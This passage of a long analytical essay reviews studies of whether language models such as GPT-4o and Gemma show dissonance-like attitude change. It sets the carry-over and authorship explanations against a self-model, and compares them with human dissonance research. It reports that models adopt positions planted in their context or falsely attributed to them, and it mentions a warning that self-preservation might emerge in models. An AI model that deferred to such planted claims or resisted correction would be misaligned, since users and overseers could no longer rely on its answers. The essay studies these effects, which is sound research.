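The reading column gives the clearest evidence of carry-over. The models had not written the text or been told that they had, yet between 7 and 27 per cent of their positions changed. The questions allowed only support or opposition, so these figures miss any shift too small to reverse an answer. Some of the changes might also have happened without the reading, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Only 1.7 per cent of GPT-5's positions changed after web research, which suggests that such random changes were rare, at least for that model.

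In the debates, each model's context contained both its own arguments and its opponent's. GPT-5 abandoned its position more often than not, though its own arguments should have helped it keep that position if it gave special weight to text it had written. Any such influence was weaker than the effect of its opponent's arguments. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. These choices changed too (in 40.6 per cent of cases for GPT-5 after a debate). Under persuasion, they kept changing over later rounds, while stated opinions changed mostly in the early ones.

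### What authorship could add

Inferring a writer from earlier text can produce an authorship effect. Human text is full of interviews, letters and forum threads in which several people speak, and a model that predicts such text well has to keep track of who holds which opinion. If Anna has praised Putin and Boris has not spoken yet, Anna's words are strong evidence of what she will say next but much weaker evidence of what he will say.

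Suppose the user writes the favourable essay and the assistant gives the answer. People who talk to each other agree somewhat more often than strangers do, so the user might write such an essay with probability 0.5 if the assistant favours Putin and 0.35 if not (these numbers are also invented). The probability that the assistant favours him then rises from 0.30 to only 0.15/0.395, or 0.38, instead of 0.66. An ideal predictor would therefore show both carry-over and an authorship effect, so finding that a model gives its own words extra weight does not by itself show anything beyond prediction.

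Having written an earlier passage can affect a model's later answers only if this leaves a trace in the text, such as a label or phrasing typical of that model, or if the system keeps some other record of the writing. Suppose two conversations contain exactly the same text, including the markers that show whose turn it is, but the model wrote an essay in one and an experimenter pasted that essay into the model's turn in the other. Without another record, the model assigns the same probabilities to its next word in both conversations, because its weights and the text are the same.

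### Three repetitions with a supplied essay

Cummins and colleagues directly tested whether authorship affects GPT-4o's later answers. Using the prompts from the first Putin study, they varied whether the essay was for or against Putin, and whether the model wrote it or the user's message already contained it. They ran the experiment first on the chat website and then through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets researchers send text to the model without the website. In a third version, they put the entire exchange into a single message and labelled the essay as the work of either the model or the user. The model had not written the essay in either case, so only the label differed.

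GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay in every condition of all three experiments. Cummins and colleagues conclude that the effect is independent of authorship and reflects "sensitivity to general context". Their results support independence in the sense that an essay shifts the ratings whoever wrote it, but to show that authorship doesn't change the size of the shift, they would need to compare the shifts. Their commentary shows average ratings with 95 per cent confidence intervals but gives no effect sizes and no test of the difference. Their results are therefore compatible with a moderate authorship effect on top of a large carry-over from the essay.

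They also did not vary whether the model was offered a choice, so their experiments provide no evidence about the extra quarter of the shift that appeared when GPT-4o was offered one.

Lehr and colleagues reply that they did not anthropomorphise the model, and they offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. To overturn the finding about authorship, new data would have to show that an essay moves the ratings clearly more when GPT-4o wrote it than when the user supplied it. Evidence about choice would address a different objection.

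In their commentary, Cummins and colleagues also argue more broadly that a dissonance account requires the model to distinguish meaningfully between text it generated and text the user provided. They say the model doesn't do this, because all text in the context window influences the output regardless of who wrote it. Text from both sources does influence the output, but that doesn't show that the model fails to distinguish them, because the markers around the text could change how much influence it has. Other researchers have tested whether they do.

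### Holding on to a visible answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a city, recorded its answer, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the original answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half the trials the model could see its original answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

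Hiding Gemma's original answer removed the model's only record of it. Gemma's final answer differed from the original in 32.5 per cent of trials when the original was hidden, and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Most of the changes followed contrary advice. After such advice, Gemma changed its answer 85.0 per cent of the time when the original was hidden and 39.2 per cent when it was visible. When the original was visible and the advice was blank or agreed with it, Gemma never changed its answer.

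Seeing the original answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer contains no new information about the city, so an ideal reasoner's confidence would not have changed. The extra confidence is therefore a mistake if it is a belief about latitudes, though it is quite reasonable as a prediction of how a person will answer when asked the same question twice.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested simpler explanations. Gemma might have copied its earlier answer without considering the question again, so they asked it which of two numbers was even, which it could do without error, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own correct answers, so it was evidently still processing the question. Text in the context might also outweigh knowledge stored in the weights.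 To test this, they put 400 invented cities and their latitudes into the context, so that everything the model needed was there. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2 per cent) than when it was hidden (33.2 per cent).

Finally, they told the model that the original answer came from a different language model of similar size. Seeing that answer then had no significant effect: the final answer differed from it in 33.2 per cent of trials when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. In this task, almost the whole effect depended on whose answer the model was told it was seeing. Carry-over from any visible text, which Cummins and colleagues favour as the explanation for the essays, contributed almost nothing.

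Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as support for a "drive for self-consistency". Their experiments make copying and a general preference for recent text unlikely, but they don't rule out the inference about writers described above, which would also give an answer more weight when it comes from the same speaker. Near the end of the paper, the researchers also suggest that a visible earlier answer may act as a proxy for the evidence that led to it. This explanation requires no drive and is close to Bem's self-perception theory, in which people work out what they think from what they did. Another result in the paper fits poorly with a drive strong enough to ignore criticism. Even when Gemma could see its own answer, it gave contrary advice about twice the weight an ideal reasoner would have.

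The researchers also found the basic difference between visible and hidden answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, another OpenAI model. But these were factual questions with brief answers, and a model that sticks to its earlier answer about a latitude might not treat an essay on a politician the same way.

### Yours, mine or another AI's

Moral questions are closer to attitudes. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They recorded each model's preferred position on each dilemma, then asked again, mentioning one of the other six positions as a previous answer and falsely attributing it to the model itself, the user or another AI. A model counted as having adopted the planted position if it now gave that position a higher probability than its original choice.

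| Model | Adopted when attributed to itself | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |

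GPT-4o, the model in the Putin experiments, adopted a position five times as often when told that the position was its own as when told that it was another AI's. So the general claim that it does not distinguish its own statements from others' is wrong, at least when the prompt labels them. The results when the answer was attributed to the user also help rule out a tendency to agree with the user as the whole explanation. A model with only that tendency should have moved most towards the user's supposed answer, and none of the eight models did.

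The effect is much weaker in most of the newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted only 13 per cent of the positions attributed to itself, about 5 percentage points more than when they were attributed to another AI. GPT-5.4 presumably also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so human text alone probably doesn't determine the strength of the effect. Wang and Koch think that training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, may have reduced it, but they did not test this. It is also unclear whether the models' age explains the difference, because Wang and Koch group Phi-4 with the newer models here but with the older ones in another of their studies, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate a model's age from its ability in their sample.

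How a planted answer is labelled can strongly affect whether a model adopts it. The original sentence was "Note that your previous answer was X". Wang and Koch removed "Note that", "your", or both, for four of the models and 20 of the dilemmas. Across the four models together, removing "your" reduced adoption significantly and removing "Note that" did not, so they conclude that the possessive is responsible. But GPT-4o's adoption rate was high only when both phrases were present. It adopted 80.6 per cent of the planted positions with both, 24.2 per cent with only "your", 13.3 per cent with only "Note that", and 10.8 per cent with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough, and the two GPT-5.4 models hardly reacted to any version.

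However, when Wang and Koch told GPT-5.4 to consider a position in answering, it adopted that position 85 per cent of the time. It seems to have treated the sentence as an instruction to follow, and a report of its own past answer as something it could set aside. GPT-4o usually followed both, adopting the position in the report 90 per cent of the time and the one it was told to consider 76 per cent of the time.

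After a model had adopted a planted position, Wang and Koch gave it an argument for the position it had originally preferred. GPT-4o kept the planted position in about a quarter of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in nearly half. GPT-4o kept about 24 per cent whether the position was attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. A person who defends commitments because they are her own should defend them more firmly than borrowed ones. However, the comparison between sources is not entirely fair, because GPT-4o adopted few positions from another AI and was probably already inclined towards those, which would make them easier to keep.

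### Why the essays could be different

The studies' results seem to conflict. Attribution made a large difference to answers about latitudes and to moral judgements, but in the experiments by Cummins and colleagues, an essay shifted the ratings regardless of who had written it. The amount of content may explain this. "Your previous answer was 6" contains no reasons for choosing 6, so it has little to influence a model that doesn't take the statement as its own. A 600-word essay contains many favourable or unfavourable claims about Putin, and these can affect a rating whoever is named as the author. The reading experiments of Geng and colleagues fit this explanation, since opinions changed there after the models read long texts by someone else.

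An answer to a moral question states the writer's view directly. An essay written on request is weaker evidence of what its writer thinks, so it should matter less who wrote it.

If this is right, the GPT-4o ratings probably contain a great deal of carry-over and perhaps a smaller authorship effect, which could have gone undetected because the three experiments included no direct comparison. Researchers could measure the authorship effect by placing the same essay in the model's turn and in the user's turn, keeping the rest of the conversation as similar as possible, and comparing the shifts in the ratings. Repeating the test with an essay about the normal distribution would show whether the change of turn alone moves the ratings.

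### Context and psychology as explanations

Even with a clean measurement, researchers could still disagree about how to interpret it. Lehr and colleagues treat the influence of the context window as a rival hypothesis, and they argue that their results on choice rule it out. Cummins and colleagues object that the context window is part of how the model works, a "computational substrate", rather than a competing explanation. Everything a model does in a conversation is a function of the text in its context, including its response to the word "choose". An analogue of selfhood would explain, at another level, why that text has the effect it does.

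That objection is sound, but it also weakens their own conclusion that the ratings reflected sensitivity to context rather than dissonance. If every effect passes through the context, showing that this one does is not evidence against a psychological explanation. By the same reasoning, one could conclude that the one-dollar students felt no dissonance because their neurons produced their answers.

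Explaining a result by "context" can mean two different things, and separating them removes much of the confusion. The first is that a model computes its answer from its context, which is true of every result and so cannot explain any particular one. The second, carry-over, is the narrower hypothesis that earlier text pulls later answers towards its content, whoever wrote it. This hypothesis can be false, and it was nearly false for Gemma's latitudes. Only carry-over competes with an explanation based on the model's own conduct, and experiments on authorship can help to decide between the two.

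Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise "Justaism", the habit of dismissing a model as "just" a next-token predictor without specifying what ability it supposedly lacks. The criticism fits the remark that the context window can explain any effect. It fits the rest of the commentary less well, because Cummins and colleagues name an ability (telling one's own text from another's), run experiments on it and say what would prove them wrong, although they may be mistaken about it.

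They also point out that trivial changes in a prompt's format or wording can alter a model's output dramatically, and that Lehr and colleagues have not shown their effect to be any different. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses arguments of this type, which try to undermine the claim that a chatbot has a mind by showing that its humanlike behaviour is fragile or has another cause. It concludes that these arguments do not settle the matter and tend to assume what they set out to prove. Human attitudes are also sensitive to wording, as survey designers know.

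But fragility is relevant to whether a particular rating came from something like dissonance, which is a much smaller question than whether chatbots have minds. Dissonance theory predicts that answers should depend on factors such as responsibility for the act, not on whether a sentence begins with "Note that". Yet adding those two words raises GPT-4o's adoption of a supposed earlier answer from 24 to 81 per cent, so the theory leaves out something important about what produces the model's answers. The inference about writers explains this result no better, since the words hardly change who is supposed to have given the answer. But it explains both carry-over and a preference for one's own statements from the same training objective, while a drive for consistency explains only the preference.

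## Why being offered a choice changed the result

Writing an essay about Putin shifted GPT-4o's ratings about a third more when researchers had offered the model a choice than when they had ordered it to write. The essays were much the same in both cases, so their text alone does not explain the difference. Lehr and colleagues attribute it to something in the model that works like a self. But the difference could also arise without a self, either because the two requests were worded differently or because the model had learned from human writing that a freely written essay is better evidence of its author's opinion than an assigned one.

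### What differed besides freedom

Both requests opened with the same cover story. The table paraphrases what followed when the researchers wanted a favourable essay.

| | With choice | Without choice |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | The model can freely choose the type of essay | The model must write the favourable essay |
| Reason | The researchers already have critical essays and need more favourable ones | None |
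| Task | Argue that Putin is either a good or a bad leader | Argue that Putin is a good leader |
| Last sentence | None added | The user insists on a positive essay |

The requests with and without choice differed in other ways too, although Lehr and colleagues write in their supporting information that they held everything except choice constant. The cover story and the later questions about Putin were the same, but only the request with choice includes a reason for wanting the favourable essay. The request without choice is also a brusque order, and it names the favourable side three times without mentioning the critical side again.

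The repetition is unlikely to explain the choice effect. If favourable words in the request had raised the ratings, the shift should have been larger under orders, which were worded entirely favourably, but it was smaller.

Tone is harder to rule out. Small changes of wording can have large effects on GPT-4o, as Wang and Koch found when they added "Note that" to a sentence about the model's supposed earlier answer. The last of the twelve pilots partly separates the effect of tone from the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues ran it through OpenAI's API, with about 20 conversations per condition, and used two versions without choice. They gave the usual order in one and told the model in the other that it had been randomly assigned to write the essay.

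The gap between the ratings after favourable and critical essays was 2.15 standard deviations with choice, 1.64 with random assignment and 1.25 under orders. Random assignment leaves the model no freer than an order does, so the last two gaps should have been equal if only freedom mattered. At face value, the 0.39 difference between them means that 43 per cent of the 0.91 difference between choice and orders comes from something else, such as the order's commanding tone. Lehr and colleagues suggest instead that an order makes the lack of choice more obvious. The 0.39 difference could also be chance, because it is a little under two standard errors. Choice still produced a significantly wider gap than random assignment (P = 0.023), which suggests that the commanding tone is not the whole explanation.

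The wording of the later questions matters too. In the tenth pilot, the researchers did not ask the model to disregard the essay, and the gap was 15 per cent wider with choice than without it. In the eleventh, they added that instruction, and the gap was 58 per cent wider. They think that without the instruction, the model treated an order to praise Putin as a sign that the user admired him and adjusted its ratings to match, which partly hid the effect of choice. It is also possible that the instruction has more effect when the essay was plainly just a task. Each pilot had only 20 conversations per condition, so the size of the change is uncertain.

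The check on essay quality does not settle why the offer of choice changed the result, because it could only show whether the offer produced better essays. Claude rated the essays without seeing the requests that had led to them. GPT-4o still had the offer in its context window when it rated Putin, so the offer could also have changed how much the essay influenced that rating.

In that check, however, Claude's estimates of what the writer thought of Putin varied much more among the favourable essays written under orders (a standard deviation of 0.76) than among those written with choice (0.28). Claude probably judged that the writers of a few of the ordered essays did not believe what they wrote. These essays cannot explain much of the choice effect, which hardly changed when the researchers controlled for Claude's ratings.

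### How people read an assigned essay

People make this kind of inference about each other. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) had 51 Duke University students read a 200-word essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. Depending on the version, the exam question told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticise it, or to choose which to do. The readers then answered ten questions about Cuba as they thought the writer honestly would, and their answers were scored from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

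In a second experiment, the text was the opening statement for a college debate. In a third, students listened to a recorded speech about racial segregation by a student from either New Jersey or Georgia, and scores ran from 15 (strongly for segregation) to 105 (strongly against it). The table gives the average attitude that readers or listeners attributed to the writer or speaker. The last column is the gap in attributed attitude between the two assigned positions, divided by the gap between the two chosen ones.

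| Experiment | Chosen, for | Chosen, against | Assigned, for | Assigned, against | Assigned gap ÷ chosen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam | 59.62 | 17.38 | 44.10 | 22.87 | 50% |
| Castro, debate | 57.67 | 22.89 | 41.33 | 23.74 | 51% |
| Segregation, northern speaker | 37.65 | 90.06 | 59.73 | 89.50 | 57% |
| Segregation, southern speaker | 28.88 | 80.80 | 47.87 | 73.15 | 49% |

Choice made a large difference, but an assigned text still had about half the effect of a chosen one, even though readers knew it was assigned. In the debate experiment, those who read the assigned defence of Castro rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris suspected that readers treated the arguments themselves as evidence, since someone who can think up a good case for Castro may partly believe it. In the third experiment they therefore gave the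 speaker a list of ready-made arguments, and the effect persisted. They concluded that people give an assigned performance more weight than is rational, a tendency psychologists now call correspondence bias.

When GPT-4o was ordered to write an essay, the gap in its ratings of Putin was 76 per cent as large as when it was given a choice. Such a large change without choice is unusual in people who write these essays, but less unusual in people who read them. The comparison with readers is rough, because the students who read essays estimated the writer's opinion, while GPT-4o gave its own rating of Putin. Still, the model's results look more like a reader's than those of a writer in a dissonance experiment.

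### Adding choice to the formula

The formula for inferring a writer from earlier text can take the request into account. The probability that the writer is of type z then depends on how likely such a writer was to produce the essay in response to that request:

p(z | essay, request) ∝ p(essay | z, request) · p(z).

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of possible writers favour Putin. When the user offers a choice but hints at a shortage of favourable essays, a supporter writes one with probability 0.9 and an opponent does so with probability 0.5. Under orders nearly everyone complies, so the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85. Once a favourable essay is in the context, the probability that its writer supports Putin is

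with choice: (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44,

under orders: (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.88 ≈ 0.32.

A chosen essay is better evidence of the writer's views than an ordered one, because opponents who had a choice were more likely to have written something else. In the earlier example, supporters give Putin a high rating 80 per cent of the time and others do so 10 per cent of the time. The probability of a high rating is then 0.31 before any essay, 0.33 after an ordered one and 0.40 after a chosen one. The calculation produces this choice effect without representing discomfort or a self.

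However, the calculation does not reproduce the large shift GPT-4o showed when ordered to write the essay. With these numbers, an ordered essay has less than a fifth of the effect of a chosen one, whereas in GPT-4o it had about three quarters. Carry-over could make up the difference, but it would have to add about 0.23 to the probability of a high rating after either kind of essay, more than twice what the inference adds after a chosen one. Less carry-over would be enough if the model had learned to read essays as people do, including their tendency to treat an assigned essay too readily as the writer's own opinion.

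### Essays that go against the usual rating

Jones and Harris expected choice to matter most when the opinion was surprising. If nearly everyone opposes Castro, an essay against him is weak evidence of its writer's attitude, whether or not it was assigned. In the debate experiment, as predicted, choice raised the attributed attitude by 16 points after the defence of Castro and changed it by less than one point after the criticism. The first experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. In the third, the prediction held only for the northern speaker.

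Nine of the pilots on GPT-4o allow a similar comparison on the original 1–7 scale. The table's control rating is the average after an essay on the normal distribution. The next two columns show how much further the rating moved in the essay's direction when the model was given a choice than when it was ordered to write. An asterisk marks the pilots in which the researchers asked the model, after the essay, whether it had chosen to write it.

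| What GPT-4o rated | Control rating | Extra shift, favourable essay | Extra shift, critical essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin as visionary | 5.85 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Xi's leadership | 5.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Xi's leadership* | 4.99 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Putin's economic policies* | 4.85 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Sisi's leadership* | 4.05 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Putin's leadership | 3.98 | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| Putin's leadership style* | 3.63 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
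| Putin's effect on Russia* | 2.96 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Putin's leadership style | 2.73 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Choice had almost no effect in some rows. Where it had a clear effect and the control rating was well away from 4, choice mattered more after the essay that contradicted that rating. For example, GPT-4o rated Putin as visionary but bad for Russia in the control condition. Choice affected the first rating mainly after essays against him, and the second after essays in his favour.

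This would be expected if the model treated its essays as a reader does, but Festinger's theory also predicts it, since only an essay that contradicts an attitude causes dissonance. The pattern could also arise because a rating that is already high has little room to rise, so a favourable essay can hardly move it under any request. The pilots had only 15 to 50 conversations for each version of each essay, and the two rows with a control rating near 4 point in opposite directions, so the pattern justifies a larger experiment but is too uncertain to rely on.

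### Bem's observers and their critics

According to Bem's self-perception theory, people draw the same inference about themselves that a reader draws about someone else. In one supporting study, Bem played listeners a tape of a man enthusiastically describing the peg-turning task from the one-dollar experiment. He told some listeners that the man had been paid one dollar and others that he had been paid twenty. Those told one dollar thought the man must have enjoyed the task more. The listeners' guesses followed the same pattern as the answers Festinger and Carlsmith's students had given about themselves, although the listeners had no access to anyone's discomfort.

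Critics replied that a correct prediction does not show how the participants reached their answers. An observer who is not hungry can predict that a man who missed lunch will eat a large dinner, but the man is still hungry. They also objected that Bem's observers did not know the participants' earlier opinions, which the participants themselves presumably did. Bem answered that earlier opinions may have little influence once a person has acted against them.

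Observers' guesses also depend on what they attend to. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focused on the person attributed the behaviour to the person's own motivation, while those who focused on the situation attributed it to outside incentives. The results of a simulation of this kind can therefore depend on how the experimenter presents the scene.

In *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977), Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed a compromise in which self-perception explains attitude change when people act in line with their attitudes, and dissonance explains it when they act against them. If that division also held for language models, a choice effect found only in essays that contradict the usual rating would favour dissonance over self-perception. But the division is based on evidence about people, and an ideal reader would produce much the same asymmetry.

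The objections to Bem are weaker for a model than for a person. A student knows things about herself that no observer can see, so she has less need to infer her opinion from her essay. In the GPT-4o experiment, the researchers varied only the text, and a reader could see all of it. The model's weights contain other information about Putin, but they were the same whether or not the model was offered a choice. Pretraining also directly rewards a model for predicting what a writer will say next from what the writer has already said and why. This is a reason to expect GPT-4o to have the ability that Bem had to argue for in people, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4o makes the inference.

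### Whether the model has to see itself as choosing

The argument for a self assumes that a context window effect would be the same with and without choice. This holds for simple carry-over, but not if the system uses the context to infer who wrote the essay and why, because an offer of choice is relevant to that inference.

This inference arguably also needs what Lehr and colleagues call "a point of cognitive reference", which here is the speaker of the assistant's turns. If a "functional analog to the human sense of self" means only that, GPT-4o probably has one, but it also has one for every other speaker it can keep track of in a conversation. The more interesting claim is that the model represents itself as having chosen, and that this representation changes its rating.

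In some pilots, the researchers asked the model about its choice after it wrote the essay. If it had been given a choice, they asked it to agree, in no more than ten words, that it had just freely chosen to write the essay. Otherwise, they asked it to acknowledge that it had no choice. They expected this to strengthen the effect, and they found significant choice effects in four of five small pilots.

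In the pilot on Xi's leadership without the question, the gap between the ratings after favourable and critical essays was 2.35 points with choice and 2.18 under orders. In the pilot with the question, the gap was slightly smaller with choice, at 1.95, and about half as large under orders, at 1.03. The effect of choice therefore seems to have grown because acknowledging the order weakened the essay's influence, not because acknowledging a choice strengthened it. A reader would discount an ordered essay in the same way. Dissonance theory also allows for this result, because an order justifies the act, but the result fits poorly with the idea that a model becomes more committed to an opinion when it considers that it chose to express it. Each pilot had 20 conversations per condition, and the two ran at different times, so a change in the model may have contributed.

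In the twelfth pilot, GPT-4o, used through the programming interface, often said it had not had a choice even when the researchers had offered one. Lehr and colleagues note that such denials should weaken any drive towards consistency. But the gap in ratings was 1.7 times as wide with choice as under orders, whether or not they asked GPT-4o if it had had a choice. When they did not ask, all of the extra shift came after favourable essays, but when they did, about a third came after critical ones.

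If the effect depended on the model regarding itself as having chosen, its frequent denials that it had a choice should have reduced the effect. Comparing the conversations in which the model denied having a choice with those in which it accepted that it had one would provide stronger evidence. The model's reports about its choice may also be a poor guide to what influences its ratings, as people's reports often are. Even so, the effect seems to follow the wording of the request more closely than it follows the model's account of itself, and inference from the text explains this more easily than a self-model does.

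The human comparison is also too weak to support this argument. A large 2024 replication suggests that people who believe they chose do not reliably change their attitudes more than people who followed orders. If so, sensitivity to choice is a doubtful sign of human-like selfhood.

### Experiments that would tell them apart

The simplest next step would be an experiment with matched wording. Researchers could use the same cover story, shortage and tone in both requests, mention both sides equally often, and change only whether the model may decide. They could also separate freedom from tone by giving a polite order in some conversations and insisting in others that the model make its own choice. If the larger shift went with politeness, freedom would explain little of it. Each version would need several paraphrases to show whether the model responds to the request's meaning or to particular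 phrases.

Researchers could also reveal the choice after the essay. They would place the same essay in the model's turn after the same neutral request, then state either that the other position would have been equally acceptable or that it would not. Neither the request nor the quality of the essay could then explain a difference in the ratings, though both a reader's inference and a self-model still could. The pilots with a question after the essay did not keep the request the same, since it had already offered or denied a choice.

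Separating those two explanations requires a test in which somebody else makes the choice. The model could read a request that either offers a student a choice or gives her an order, followed by the student's essay. Researchers would then ask, in separate conversations, what the student thinks of Putin and what the model thinks of him. If choice affected the model's estimate of the student's opinion, that would show that the model makes the inference Jones and Harris found in people. If the model's own rating also moved further when the student had chosen, the words about choice would be affecting that rating even though the model had made no choice. The self-model explanation requires choice to affect the model's own rating only when the choice was supposedly the model's, and by more than the inference about a speaker can explain.

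The Claude check could have served as a version of Bem's simulation. Claude estimated each writer's opinion of Putin from the essay alone. If it had also seen the request, the researchers could have compared its estimates with GPT-4o's ratings. If choice affected an outside reader's estimates as much as it affected GPT-4o's ratings, little of the effect would need a self to explain it. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because Claude and GPT-4o may read the same text differently. For that reason, GPT-4o should also act as the outside reader.

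Varying payment instead of choice would test whether the effect extends beyond words such as "must" and "insist". The researchers could offer to give a charity one dollar or a thousand dollars for the essay. Dissonance and a reader's inference both predict a smaller shift after the larger offer, because a thousand dollars is an obvious reason to write, while simple carry-over predicts no difference. The test could therefore count against an explanation based on the tone of an order, but it could not distinguish discomfort from inference. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people, and by the mid-1970s some had concluded that no experiment could make the two theories give contradictory predictions. A language model might also give the expected answer because its training data included the one-dollar experiment, which is among the best-known results in psychology.

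## Whether models learned the behaviour or read about the experiments

GPT-4o could have learned the choice effect from human writing in two ways. It could have learned from examples of the behaviour, such as someone who picked a cramped flat telling friends how convenient the location is, or from descriptions of the experiments. Textbooks and magazine articles state that people change their attitudes more when they feel free to choose, so a model could learn the pattern from them without seeing any examples of people justifying their choices. The second route is a case of contamination, which means that the training text contains the experiment being run or its expected result.

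The two routes support different conclusions about language. If GPT-4o learned from people's own accounts of their behaviour, it learned a pattern that would be in the text even if no psychologist had noticed it, and Lehr and colleagues would have a case that language can transmit the behaviour itself. If it learned from textbooks, it learned a theory about people, which it could have learned just as well if the theory were false. Similarly, a model can learn from medical writing how people with migraines behave, but that doesn't show that language is enough to transmit migraines.

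Lehr's phrase "training on human language alone" would be literally true either way, but the difference matters for his group's warning that self-preservation or aggression might arise as consistency did. If models pick up such behaviour mainly from descriptions of it, developers could try to filter those descriptions out of the training data, but they could hardly filter out every trace of how people behave.

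A model could be influenced by descriptions of dissonance without remembering a particular experiment. Buttlar and colleagues illustrate the later versions of dissonance theory with a man called Paul, who is troubled about eating meat only if he feels he had a choice, believes it harms animals and feels responsible. A model could learn a general rule from passages like this and apply it to an essay about Putin.

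Ordinary human writing and textbook accounts of the experiments usually agree, so we can learn which one a model is drawing on from cases where the textbooks are wrong about people. The choice effect may be one of these cases.

### Thirty-nine laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest dissonance experiment so far. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants and kept 3,822 after excluding some, such as students who had guessed the purpose. The researchers modelled the procedure on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten students in each group and found a very large effect (d = 2.40).

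In nearly all the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large tuition increase. A committee wanted arguments on both sides and already had enough against the increase. In the high-choice group, the experimenter told students that writing in favour was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told students to begin. A third group had the same freedom as the high-choice group but wrote a neutral essay suggesting other policies for future committees to examine. Most students had also rated the policy at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how each student's attitude changed, which Festinger and Carlsmith could not do.

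The table gives the averages. Attitudes and felt freedom are on scales from 1 to 9, and feeling conflicted is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | High choice, for the policy | Low choice, for the policy | High choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude after the essay | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier rating | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
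| Felt conflicted while writing | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Telling students they were free made them feel much freer (d = 0.77) but did not change their attitudes. After the essay, the difference in attitude between high and low choice was d = −0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), whereas earlier meta-analyses had put the effect in such experiments at 0.51 or 0.81. Students who freely wrote for the policy were slightly more favourable to it afterwards than those who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). Measuring change since the earlier rating gave similar results (d = 0.02 for choice and 0.31 for the essay), as did leaving out students who had refused or ignored the instructions.

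Vaidis and colleagues think the essay effect may support Festinger's original emphasis on inconsistency, since students who argued for the policy also felt more conflicted and uncomfortable. They consider this evidence against self-perception, which involves no discomfort. But discomfort can accompany a change of attitude without causing it, and their further analysis did not support a causal role for discomfort. Among students who freely wrote for the policy, those who felt more uncomfortable were less favourable to it afterwards. The experiment also cannot rule out that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, as Janis and King proposed. This self-persuasion is the closest human counterpart to carry-over in a language model.

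### Freedom given and freedom felt

In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the replication's data using the students' own reports of how free they had felt, rather than whether they had received the reminder. Among students who had argued for the unpopular policy, only those who reported high freedom changed their attitudes to match the essay. Pauer and colleagues conclude that perceived choice is crucial after all, and that laboratory settings or changes over the decades may explain why the usual manipulation failed.

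In *When Replication Fails* (2024), the replicators, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, point out that nobody had planned this analysis in advance and that it is a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing in favour of them and also be harder to persuade, without either causing the other. People who generally feel in control of their lives might also find it easier to change their minds. Pauer and colleagues found the opposite relationship among students who wrote the neutral essay, and Sleegers and colleagues say it is unclear how dissonance theory would explain that.

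The original experiment also provides a stronger objection. The experimenter reminded randomly chosen students of their freedom, which raised how free they felt by two points out of nine, but the average attitude in that group did not rise. If feeling free caused attitudes to change, it should have risen at least a little, unless the reminder also had some opposite effect.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, two psychologists who defend the theory, argued that the low-choice students had felt too free. Their average rating of 4.44 was near the middle of the scale, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies whose low-choice groups had felt even freer, and the researchers had interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory. They also collected 104 earlier studies of this type, which averaged about 17 people per condition. Reliably detecting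 a typical effect in social psychology takes 86 per condition. None of the studies had that many, and none had registered its plan in advance. Sleegers and colleagues suspect that many failed experiments went unpublished.

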